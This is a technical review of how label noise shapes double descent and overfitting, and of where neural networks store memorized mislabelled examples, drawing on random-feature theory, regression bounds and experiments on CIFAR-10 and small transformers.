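*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) objects that the variance attributed to each source depends on the order in which the sources are separated. Suppose a prediction is the product of two coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. Its variance is 1, but averaging over either coin gives zero whatever the other coin shows, so neither coin explains any variance alone. If we hold one coin fixed, all of the variance appears to come from the other. In the random-feature model, one order attributes the variance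 to the first-layer weights and the opposite order attributes it to the training data.

They avoid this problem by giving each combination of sources its own term. No source produces the peak alone, because only two terms diverge at the threshold: the interaction between the inputs and the weights, and the interaction between the inputs, the weights and the label noise.

The two teams agree on the total variance, and their results for label noise are compatible. D'Ascoli and colleagues include the interaction between weights and inputs in the variance from the weights, and the interaction between weights, inputs and noise in the variance from noise. The teams therefore disagree about names, but the names affect what we would expect to remove the peak. Averaging the predictions of many models with different first-layer weights removes both diverging terms, even if every model trains on the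 same noisy labels. Adlam and Pennington find it odd that a quantity named after noise shrinks when the noise has not changed.

They conclude that label noise makes double descent worse but does not cause it. The first claim follows from their formulas, in which noise adds a diverging term proportional to its variance. The second is a little too strong, because that term would produce a peak even if the other term stayed finite. Label noise is more accurately described as one of two causes in this model.

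d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested the effect of averaging on real networks. They trained five-layer networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, scaled so that the weights moved little. For single networks, test error peaked at about 30 units per layer. For averages of 20 networks, it was roughly flat beyond that size.

Noise has a similar role in some models that learn their own features. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) measures overfitting by how far the final test error lies above its lowest point during training. In its simulations, the networks overfit even with noise-free labels, and label noise increased the overfitting.

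### The argument from pseudorandom labels

Nakkiran and colleagues use a thought experiment to support their view that misspecification is the underlying cause. Suppose the wrong labels are pseudorandom instead of random, meaning that a fixed procedure computes them from the images, but no network of the type in question can distinguish them from random ones. For instance, the procedure could scramble each image's pixel values into a number between 0 and 1, as a cryptographic hash function does, and change the label whenever that number is below 0.2.

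The labels now contain no randomness, so someone who knew the procedure could predict every label, including the changed ones. For a network that cannot discover the procedure, the changed labels are no more predictable than before, so its test error should have the same peak. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that adding label noise is merely a proxy for making the labels harder for the model to express.

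They did not run this experiment, but we can check a version of it using linear regression with hidden features. The hidden part of the label, w·θ, is a fixed function of the complete data, but it can't be predicted from the observed features. It affects the variance exactly as random noise does, which supports the claim that a peak doesn't need randomness.

Noise is more than a proxy for misspecification. Hastie and colleagues' first model has no misspecification, because the regression can represent the true rule perfectly, but any σ² above zero still makes the risk diverge at γ = 1.

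*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) found a similar result in image networks. Every CIFAR-10 training image was given a random label, so the correct prediction for any image was a probability of 0.1 for each class. A network can make this prediction exactly by setting its last layer's weights and biases to zero. Still, the test loss of five-layer CNNs trained with SGD peaked near the threshold. At width 14 it averaged 8.66, while the best possible value was about 2.30.

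This peak was in cross-entropy loss and could not appear in the error rate, because no classifier can do better than chance on random labels. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged the predictions of networks drawn from an approximate Bayesian posterior, which weights parameter settings by how well they explain the data and how plausible they were beforehand. At the same width, the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.30. As in the random-feature models, the peak came from using a single fitted model.

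A larger model can reduce misspecification but not label noise. In the example with a = 2, the hidden share of the signal falls from 25% at γ = 1 to 11% at γ = 2, while any label noise would have the same variance at both sizes. One could defend the original claim by counting each random label as part of the true rule, so that a network that cannot predict those labels is misspecified by definition. But this would make the claim a matter of wording and hide the practical difference between misspecification and noise.

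### How much of a peak comes from label noise

In linear regression, the share of the diverging term that comes from label noise depends on how the noise variance σ² compares with the hidden signal r²(1 − κ). If both are 0.1, each accounts for half of the term. If the noise variance stays at 0.1 but the hidden signal is only 0.01, noise accounts for about 91%. Gu and colleagues' view that double descent comes from noisy data is therefore wrong in general, but nearly right for a model that can express almost all of the true rule.

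The same reasoning fits the ResNets on CIFAR-10, which had a plateau with the original labels and a peak once 5% of the labels were wrong. Those networks may have had little residual error until the experimenters added some. This is only an analogy, since the formulas assume fixed features and the networks learned theirs.

For a linear model, an experimenter could estimate the residual error already in a dataset by adding noise of several known variances to its labels. Near the threshold, risk rises linearly with the added variance, so extending the line back to zero risk would give the estimate if the bias is small. The estimate would still combine existing label errors with signal that the model misses, and separating the two would require corrected labels.

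## What fitting every wrong label costs as models grow

Far beyond the interpolation threshold, test error has fallen from its peak, but the model still fits every wrong label. One-nearest-neighbour classification is a simple example of how this can cause errors on new examples. The classifier stores the training set and gives each new example the label of the most similar stored one. It fits every training label exactly because each training example is most similar to itself.

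Suppose two classes never overlap and a share η of the training labels is flipped at random. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the label of the closest training example. With plenty of data, the two almost always belong to the same true class, so the prediction is wrong when the neighbour's label is wrong, and clean test error is about η. At η = 0.2, clean test error is about 20%, and the error against equally noisy test labels is about 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. More data brings the nearest neighbour closer but doesn't reduce the error, because the neighbour still has a 20% chance of a wrong label.

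A vote among the five nearest stored examples would be wrong only about 5.8% of the time. But its predictions would differ from some of the training labels, so it does not interpolate.

The 32% agrees with Cover and Hart's classic 1967 result that the nearest-neighbour rule's error is at most twice the lowest achievable error, which is 20% here. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) cites this result, along with names for three possible outcomes of overfitting. Overfitting is benign if the extra error vanishes as the data grow, tempered if it levels off at a moderate value, and catastrophic if it ruins the predictions. The nearest-neighbour rule's overfitting is tempered.

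### The lowest possible cost in a linear model

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, calculated the least that interpolation can cost in linear regression. They assume that the true rule is linear in d features and that the n training labels contain independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Even someone who knew the true coefficients would have to depart from them to fit the noise. The best exact fit departs as little as possible, and its extra squared error on new examples is

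eᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹e.

Here e contains the noise values in the training labels, and B is the matrix of training features, transformed so that the features are uncorrelated and have variance one. When d is much larger than n, the training examples are nearly perpendicular and each has a squared length of about d. BBᵀ is then close to d times the identity matrix, so the cost is about the sum of the squared noise values divided by d, or σ²n/d.

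With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, fitting the noise adds 0.1σ² to the expected test error. (The variance formula for the minimum-norm solution gives 0.11σ² at the same ratio.) A model that filtered out the noise perfectly would have no added error. Increasing the size of the dataset does not reduce the added error if the ratio stays the same. With ten features per example, it is about 0.1σ² for a thousand examples or a million. It vanishes only if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. If d = n², for instance, it is about σ²/n.

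### Where the noise goes, and some of the signal

Muthukumar and colleagues use waves to explain how extra features absorb noise. Suppose n training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the features are d waves of different frequencies. Two waves whose frequencies differ by n have identical values at every training input but differ in between. If d is ten times n, every pattern in the training labels matches ten features equally well.

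The minimum-norm solution divides the coefficient equally among the ten waves, because the squares of ten coefficients of 0.1 add up to 0.1, while the square of a single coefficient of 1 is 1. At the training inputs, the ten waves add up to the full noisy label. Elsewhere they partly cancel, and the noise causes only a tenth of the squared error it would cause with n features.

Unfortunately, the minimum-norm solution treats the signal the same way. If the true value is 1 everywhere, the constant feature should have a coefficient of 1. It gets 0.1, and nine irrelevant waves share the other 0.9. The model fits the training data perfectly but loses most of the signal between the training inputs. Muthukumar and colleagues call this "bleeding". In one of their simulations, 500 features determined the labels of 5,000 examples. As the researchers added irrelevant features, test error approached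 that of always predicting zero.

The signal survives if the features that carry it start out on a larger scale than the others, since a larger feature needs a smaller coefficient. Let w₀ be the scale of the true feature. The share of the signal that stays with it is

w₀² / (w₀² + sum of the squared scales of the features that match it).

If the constant feature has a scale of 1 and the nine waves that match it have a scale of 0.1, this share is 1/1.09, or 92%. The fit also keeps noise that resembles the constant, but this adds little error if only a few of the n possible patterns have a large feature of their own. Interpolation is therefore harmless only if a few large features carry the signal and many small ones absorb the noise. Adding parameters provides the small features, but it doesn't guarantee that the large ones carry the signal.

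Methods that prefer to use few features can recover a signal that depends on few features, but they also fit the noise with few features, so the noise adds more error than it does with the minimum-norm solution. Muthukumar and colleagues first estimated the signal with such a method, then fit the leftover noise with the minimum-norm solution. The error of this combined method shrinks as fast as that of any interpolating model, up to a constant factor.

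### A simulation with very large label errors

In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) tested the minimum-norm solution on much cruder label errors. Twenty features determined the labels, and the basic training sets had 50 examples. Werner added 100 to the values of 10%, 25% or 50% of the training labels, left the test data clean and averaged the results of 500 runs. Test error peaked at 50 features and then fell. At 5,000 features it was comparable to the error after training on uncontaminated data, even when half the labels were wrong.

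The simulation is good evidence that extra features can dilute huge label errors, but not that the resulting model predicts well. The features were independent and all on the same scale, so the regression formulas imply that a model with 100 times as many features as training examples keeps only about 1% of the signal. Its error should be close to that of always predicting zero, even if its training labels are correct. When the signal was stronger than the ordinary noise, models trained on clean data had their lowest error at 20 features, and no larger model matched it.

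Dilution also failed in some runs. When the features averaged 5 instead of 0, the error after the peak stayed about as high as with few features, probably because such features share a large constant component that lets the model learn the average label error (50, if half the labels are 100 too high) as if it were signal. With correlated features, the error at 5,000 features fell but stayed considerably higher than after clean training.

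### When error rises again at large widths

So far, adding parameters has reduced the harm that fitting wrong labels does to test performance. But in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found that when label noise is high enough relative to the number of training examples, test loss can rise again after its second descent as networks get wider. They call this the final ascent.

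They trained two-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The noise rate at which the rise appeared depended on several other choices:

- **Weight decay.** On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, squared loss and a fifth of the images per network, weight decay of 0.0005 gave ordinary double descent. Doubling it produced a final ascent.
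- **Type of noise.** With all of CIFAR-10 and cross-entropy loss, 40% symmetric noise did not produce the rise, but 30% class-conditional noise did.
- **Number of examples.** At 60% noise, the rise appeared when networks trained on a twentieth of either MNIST or CIFAR-10. It disappeared with half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

A training method designed to resist noisy labels brought the rise back on the full CIFAR-10 set at 40% symmetric noise. Xue and colleagues conclude that the rise is very likely in practice even at low noise rates. Their results support this for small datasets and strong regularization, but less so for large datasets with random errors.

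Their theory uses a linear network with a random, fixed first layer, like the one in which Yang and colleagues found a hidden hump in variance. Let r again be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input dimensions, and let q be the noise variance multiplied by the input dimensions and divided by the number of examples. The theory assumes far more examples than input dimensions, with noise strong enough that q stays fixed. Noise adds a second variance term, which only rises as the network widens. With a vanishingly small ridge penalty, this term is

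qr when r ≤ 1, and q when r > 1.

With a larger penalty, the term approaches q more gradually. The table gives the test error that follows from their model, with q = 0.64 in the noisy cases.

| Hidden units per input dimension (r) | No noise, penalty 0.05 | Noise, penalty 0.05 | Noise, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
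| 10 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In both noisy columns, the error approaches 0.64 as the width increases. A fixed penalty restrains a wide network less, because the fit can be spread over many units, each with a small coefficient. The network then fits more of the noise. In the table, the stronger penalty gives a lower error at every width. Xue and colleagues say that stronger regularization "exacerbates" the final ascent, but the rise is steeper only because the lowest point is so much lower.

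This theory is consistent with the result that extra features absorb noise. Each hidden unit in a linear network is a weighted sum of the inputs, so once there are as many units as inputs, more units add no new directions for the noise to spread across. Real networks are nonlinear and can gain new features as they widen, which may be why the loss rose in many of the experiments only when the noise rate was high or there was little data.

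### Sparser networks

Xue and colleagues also varied a network's density, the share of its weights left to train after the rest are removed at random. In a three-layer version of their linear model, reducing the density to a fraction α has the same effect as dividing the penalty by α. Training only 10% of the weights with a penalty of 0.05 would therefore give the results in the last column of the table.

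In the experiments, denser networks did better when there was little noise, as on MNIST with correct labels and CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. At 50% noise on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, test loss was lowest at an intermediate density. The same happened at noise rates of 30% and 70% on car photographs with real labelling mistakes from the web, so the effect is less likely to be a product of artificial noise.

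The lowest losses came from wide networks with very few trainable weights. Adjusting density also reached a lower loss than adjusting weight decay, although the linear theory treats the two as equivalent. So the theory probably leaves out part of why sparse networks do better.

### Classifiers with a fixed number of parameters per example

In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. As they widened the networks up to fourfold, accuracy at the end of training kept improving, while accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed. This is compatible with the experiments by Xue and colleagues, who also saw no final ascent on the full CIFAR-10 set at 40% symmetric noise. A fourfold increase may also be too small to reach the widths where an ascent would begin.

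Wen and colleagues wanted to explain why a ResNet50's test loss rose as it fitted more of the ImageNet training set over 500 epochs, while a ResNet18's test loss on CIFAR-10 did not. They suggest the cause is a combination of wrong or ambiguous ImageNet labels and mild overparameterization, with only about ten parameters per image.

Their theorem covers a linear classifier for two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds. The overparameterization ratio γ is a constant greater than 1, and the clouds are well separated, with the separation growing slowly as the dataset grows. Training continues until the classifier fits every label with the largest possible margin. If the labels are correct, clean test error falls towards zero as n grows. If a share η is wrong, the error never falls below a positive constant, which for small values has the form

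(η/(cγ)) × exp(−cγ/η),

where c is an unspecified constant. Stopping the same noisy training run early allows the error to fall towards zero again. At a fixed γ, label noise therefore decides whether interpolation is harmless, and a larger sample does not help.

The theorem guarantees that some harm remains, but the guaranteed minimum can be negligible. If c were 1, it would be an extra error of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ with ten parameters per example and 20% noise. The experiments are better evidence of practical harm. When Wen and colleagues flipped 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, test accuracy rose and then fell during training, with a sharper fall at higher noise rates.

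The explanation for ImageNet is less certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how parameters in a linear model correspond to those in a network. A ResNet50 is also far too small to interpolate ImageNet, by Belkin and colleagues' estimate of the threshold.

Large models can also overfit harmfully without any wrong labels. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing random noise added to training images. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained them on photographs of faces, with several fixed patterns of noise for each photograph. As the models grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but it settled above its earlier minimum.

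The largest models had learned to remove noise in a way that led back to the training photographs, so their bias grew even as their variance shrank. With early stopping, test loss fell steadily as model size increased. A rise in loss at large sizes therefore doesn't by itself show that wrong labels caused it. Xue and colleagues have stronger evidence because they varied the noise rate directly.

### Very high-dimensional data

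Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, also study linear classifiers with the largest possible margin, but with many more features. In a simple version of their setting, the number of features p grows faster than about n², and each feature has a variance of one around its class centre. The two centres lie at a distance s on either side of zero. Up to a constant factor, the extra error is at most

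(1/(1 − 2η)²) × (ηn/p + 1/s² + p/(ns⁴)).

A stronger signal, meaning a larger s, shrinks the last two terms but not the first, because the classifier has to override the signal on every flipped example and a stronger signal takes a larger override. If the classifier uses the true signal with strength a, the other features must contribute at least 1 + a in the wrong direction on each flipped example. These features are nearly perpendicular from one example to the next and have a squared length of about p, so fitting ηn flipped examples adds about ηn(1 + a)²/p to the squared size of the classifier's weights. Divided by a², this increase can never fall below ηn/p.

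With 1,000 examples, a million features and 20% noise, ηn/p is 0.0002. At s = 100 the other two terms add up to 0.00011, so most of the bound already comes from the flipped labels.

Interpolation is benign in this setting if s grows faster than (p/n)^(1/4), and it provably fails otherwise. The outcome depends on the number of features and the strength of the signal. The noise rate affects only the size of the error, as long as it stays below one half. More features reduce the effect of the flipped labels, but they also make a weak signal harder to detect, as in regression.

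Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, prove a similar result for a two-layer transformer and any label noise rate below one half. Each input has one part that contains the signal and another that contains only random noise. Let n be the number of training examples and S the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the random part. If n × S² is above a constant, the transformer learns the signal and its test error approaches the label noise rate, the lowest possible error against noisy labels. If n × S² is too small, it memorizes the random parts of the inputs and its test loss stays high.

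This theorem is not very informative about the harm from wrong labels in particular. The lower bound on the loss in the harmful case is 0.483 even when every label is correct, so the transformer fails because it never learns the signal. The theorem also requires at least about n⁴ input dimensions, which is a trillion for 1,000 examples. The paper's definition of the data also ties the signal to the recorded label instead of the true one. This is probably a slip, because taken literally, it would make a flipped label agree with its input, leaving no wrong label to memorize.

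### Data with a fixed number of dimensions

In most real datasets, the number of input dimensions stays fixed as examples are added. Karhadkar and colleagues study this case for functions that fit every noisy label while staying about as smooth as possible. They measure smoothness by the size of a function's derivatives, and their theorem covers a limited range of such measures. They also assume that the true rule is smooth, that the data cover their region without gaps or extreme concentrations, and that the noise is present everywhere. However large the sample, the extra error then stays above a positive constant that depends on factors including the noise and the dimension.

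The proof resembles the nearest-neighbour argument. Each of n training points has a region around it that takes up about 1/n of the space. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label cannot return to the correct value immediately, so it is wrong over some fixed share of that point's region. If the share is 10% and a fifth of the labels are wrong, the predictions are wrong over about 2% of the whole space. With ten times as many examples, there would be ten times as many wrong patches, each a tenth of the size, so the total would still be about 2%.

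Overfitting can be less harmful in higher dimensions. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result for two-layer networks trained on examples that all have the same true label, with some labels flipped. Overfitting was benign when the number of dimensions was above about n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension. A less smooth function can also avoid the harm without extra dimensions if it fits each wrong label with a spike so narrow that almost no new example lands on it. Karhadkar and colleagues cite Haas and others (2023), who showed that kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted combination of the training examples, can do this if the reach of each example's influence is chosen suitably.

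## Where networks store mislabelled examples

The harm a wrong label does depends on how a model fits it, so researchers have looked inside trained networks to see how this fitting works. They say a network has memorized a training label when it reproduces the label even though the general pattern in the data does not predict it. Mislabelled examples are convenient for studying memorization because the general pattern does not lead to their labels. If a network classifies a picture of a frog as "ship" because its label was "ship", it cannot have learned that from what ships look like.

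### Random labels and the order of learning

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, fitted all the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. When trained on the original labels, it also fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

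When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. They therefore learned from the correct labels while memorizing the random ones. Weight decay did not stop Inception from fitting the random labels on CIFAR-10, although it did stop AlexNet, an older network.

These experiments show that networks can memorize a whole dataset, but not that they do so when the labels are correct. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on noise. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network classified some images correctly almost every time and others almost never, as we would expect if it learns shared patterns that some images fit better. When they replaced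 the images with random noise, the examples differed no more than they would by chance.

Arpit and colleagues also counted the images whose predicted class changes when the pixels change slightly. Networks trained on noise had many more of these, which suggests more intricate boundaries between classes. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize later, an order that some training methods for noisy labels use. They also found that networks trained on partly noisy digit data needed to be larger to reach their best accuracy. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from the real data. On CIFAR-10, however, they saw this effect with noisy images but not with random labels.

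In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu report the opposite order. Their networks learned addition modulo 113, and each training step used the whole training set. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, and the gap was larger at lower noise rates. Their explanation starts from the two gradients that make up each step, g_c from the correctly labelled examples and g_w from the mislabelled ones. For a small step, the average loss on the mislabelled examples falls in proportion to

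g_w · (g_c + g_w) / number of mislabelled examples.

The same formula with g_c in front, divided by the number of correctly labelled examples, gives the fall for those examples. Liu and Lu argue that the fall for mislabelled examples can be larger early in training because there are fewer of them to divide by. This only partly explains the effect, since having fewer mislabelled examples would usually also make g_w smaller. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels and pushes the weights in a different direction.

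Liu and Lu also report the effect on handwritten digits, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. With 5% noise, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. A network that misclassifies 97.14% of images will match a randomly chosen wrong label about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the time without having memorized any. The same calculation comes within about half a percentage point of their other three early results. By the second epoch, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones.

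The result for modular addition is harder to dismiss, because an accidental match is rare with 113 possible answers. The task probably explains it, since these networks fit their whole training set long before they learn the rule, and until then a correct answer is as arbitrary as a wrong one. The order that Arpit and colleagues describe requires a pattern that the network can learn early, which photographs and ordinary addition seem to provide.

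Wrong labels can also affect a network before it reproduces them. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) examined ResNet18s trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. The networks still predicted the original class for 71–79% of the mislabelled training images and the wrong label for only 7–11%. But the hidden-layer outputs, viewed as points, already formed a different shape for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled ones. A measure of the number and size of the loops in that shape was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as high for the mislabelled images. The difference was not detectable at epoch 10. It may only reflect how widely each class is spread out, because it was no longer detectable after allowing for that spread.

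### Late layers or scattered neurons

Earlier research placed memorization in a network's last layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) cites two such studies, both from 2021. Baldock and others looked for the first layer at which an example's nearest neighbours indicate the network's final prediction. For mislabelled examples, this happened only in the last few layers. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* reached a similar conclusion from the geometry of each layer's output.

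Comparisons between networks also link memorization to the later layers. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes separately trained networks whose early layers were about equally similar whether the networks generalized or memorized. In the late layers, the networks that generalized resembled one another much more than those that memorized did. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that pretraining on random labels can help a network learn a new task, but can also hurt because the later layers become specialized.

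Maini and colleagues tested the idea more directly, using two sizes of ResNet and a small vision transformer. They made 10% of the labels wrong in three image datasets. First they compared the gradients from the mislabelled and correctly labelled examples. At every layer, the mislabelled 10% contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90%, and in nearly the opposite direction. They take this conflict as a sign that fitting wrong labels may be harmful in practice. But two gradients must point in nearly opposite directions whenever their sum is small compared with each of them, so the conflict doesn't tell us much about predictions on new images.

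Their next test was layer rewinding. They took a fully trained network, replaced one layer's weights with its weights from an earlier epoch, and measured accuracy on the training set. The network had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30. If one layer had stored the rest, rewinding it to an epoch before then should have erased them. Rewinding a single layer did not erase them, and rewinding the final layers had little effect. The layers that mattered most differed between networks but were similar for correctly labelled and mislabelled examples.

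They then reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer using only correctly labelled examples. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the recorded wrong labels for nearly all the mislabelled examples. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to reproduce those labels. A failure to recover the wrong labels would be weaker evidence, because retraining might have found a different way to fit the correct ones.

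The results of Baldock's team and Maini's team are compatible, because a wrong label may become readable only near the output even if weights throughout the network help produce it. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) still found no consensus on which parts of a network are responsible.

For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled examples, Maini and colleagues also searched for the neuron whose removal would most damage the prediction on that example while preserving predictions on others. They set its output to zero and repeated the search until the prediction changed. In convolutional layers, a "neuron" here means a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image. Changing the prediction took 5.1 removals on average for mislabelled examples and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Fewer than 10 were enough for over 90% of the memorized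 examples. The neurons found for mislabelled examples were scattered over several layers, and removing them did less damage to predictions on the rest of the training set than removing those found for correctly labelled examples.

Memorized predictions are easy to break, but a prediction that changes when five neurons are removed may still depend on many others. This fragility can help detect wrong labels. Ranking examples by how few neurons had to be removed to change their predictions gave an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a random mislabelled example ranked as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one 89% of the time. Two existing methods scored 0.87 and 0.93.

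### Correct answers inside small language models

Researchers can use arithmetic and simple relationship questions to check whether a network that has memorized a wrong answer still computes the right one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two such tasks, with 5% of the answers wrong. The first task was to add two four-digit numbers, with each wrong sum chosen to differ from the correct one in every digit. The second asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, the model has to recall that Adam's mentor is Drew and then that Drew has a crush on Helen.

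By step 4,000, the addition model gave the correct sum for close to 100% of the training questions with wrong recorded answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the recorded wrong answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them and still answered new questions almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues used two methods to look for the correct answers in the final models. The first, the logit lens, takes the output of an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for each possible next symbol. In the layer before the last, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The second method, used for the relationship questions, was to train linear classifiers, called probes, to read the answer from the activations. Partway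 through the network, a probe recovered the correct person for over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by chance. The models therefore still computed correct answers but replaced them with the memorized ones in later layers.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so Du and colleagues tested what happens when that information is removed. They erased whatever linear probes could detect about the person in the middle, such as Drew, from one layer's activations, then let the model continue. This reduced its accuracy on new questions most, but it also substantially reduced its recall of memorized wrong answers. The model therefore recalled wrong answers partly through the same intermediate step that leads to the right ones, rather than only by linking the words of the question directly to the wrong name.

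They next disabled individual attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. In the addition model, disabling heads that read the first digits of both numbers badly damaged correct addition but did less harm to memorized wrong answers. Disabling heads that read the second digits harmed memorized answers about as much but did little harm to correct addition. Memorized answers thus depend a little on many parts of the input, whereas an entry in a lookup table should be unrecoverable if any part of its key is lost.

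In one example, the training set gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the model memorized this answer, one neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards, the neuron's overall pattern was much the same, but its activation for this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activations in the higher layers, the model lost much of its ability to recall wrong answers, and its accuracy on new questions returned to 100%.

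This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, though it comes from small models with few wrong labels. The researchers got similar results with 2% and 10% noise, and acknowledge that accuracy on new questions would eventually collapse if the noise rate kept rising.

### A rule that survives 80 percent wrong answers

Liu and Lu tested far more label noise using modular addition. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums. At a noise rate of 80%, only about 1,280 of the training answers were correct.

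Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights: one for the first number a, one for the second number b and one for the possible answers c. Networks trained on correct answers develop weights that rise and fall like waves. The mathematics is simplest for neurons that square their input. Suppose a neuron adds cos(A) and cos(B), where

A = 2πωa/113 + φ₁ and B = 2πωb/113 + φ₂.

Here ω is a whole-number frequency, and φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. Squaring the sum of the waves produces a term cos(A + B), which depends only on a + b and stays the same if a + b changes by 113. If the answer weights follow the wave cos(2πωc/113 + φ₁ + φ₂), the contributions of many neurons with different frequencies and shifts add up at the correct c and largely cancel at other values.

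The networks that Liu and Lu studied mainly used ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs instead of squaring them. Their weights contained similar waves plus an irregular remainder. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's answer weights, kept that frequency in all three lists and discarded the rest. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network could reach near-perfect accuracy on new sums. A network built from the discarded remainders still fitted many wrong labels but did poorly on new sums.

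Liu and Lu also tried removing whole neurons. They ranked neurons by how wave-like they were, or by how strongly they could affect the output, and kept the best ones. This improved accuracy, but far less than the frequency filter did, because the rule and the wrong answers shared neurons. The filter also helped a transformer on the same task. Keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in its last layer reduced its accuracy on wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. But the filter works only if we already know that the rule consists of waves, and nobody has a comparable description of how to recognize a frog in a photograph.

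### Isolated points or whole neighbourhoods

In work on image networks, Gu and colleagues propose that large networks isolate mislabelled examples among correctly labelled examples of their true class, so a new image is more likely to resemble a correctly labelled example than a mislabelled one. To test this, they used the output of the layer before the classifier to find each mislabelled training image's nearest correctly labelled neighbours, then checked whether most of these belonged to the image's original class.

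With simple networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, the share of mislabelled examples that passed this test rose from about 70% before the interpolation threshold to nearly 100% beyond it. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, it fell near the threshold and then recovered to about 60%. In both cases the share followed test accuracy. For ResNet18s, however, it fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there, because the neighbours of a mislabelled image now came from the class of its wrong label. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their hypothesis. Test error still fell beyond the threshold in these networks, so the isolation of mislabelled examples in the last hidden layer cannot be necessary for the second descent.

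*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) supports isolation in simple networks. The study compared networks trained with and without label noise by checking whether images that were nearest neighbours in one were still close together in the other. Moderate noise made almost no difference in the hidden layers of very wide networks, but it did affect the ten class scores just before the output. This would explain why Chou and colleagues could improve a noisy network by training a new linear classifier on its features.

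The hidden layers may have been unaffected by the noise partly because even correct labels had little effect on them. In wide networks trained on correctly labelled digits, the hidden layer closely resembled one with random, untrained weights. Training on completely random labels did change the hidden layer, and made it less useful than the untrained version for classifying digits.

Isolation may therefore depend on the type of network. The retraining test by Maini and colleagues agrees with the ResNet18 result. They trained a new last layer only on correct labels, and their ResNet still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, probably because the earlier layers had already moved those images towards the wrong classes.

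Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, studied the space of images instead of the features inside the network. They trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and made copies of each training image with some of its finest detail deleted. If the networks fitted wrong labels only in narrow spikes around the mislabelled images, these small changes should have restored the right prediction. For networks near the interpolation threshold, the loss changed sharply around each image. The largest networks confidently gave the wrong label to the altered copies of mislabelled images too.

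This does not rule out isolation, because the two tests cover different distances. An image with a little detail removed is much closer to the original than any other photograph in the dataset is. A region of wrong predictions can therefore include all such copies but almost no new photographs. The wrong labels would then mostly harm predictions on near-duplicates of mislabelled examples, such as neighbouring video frames.

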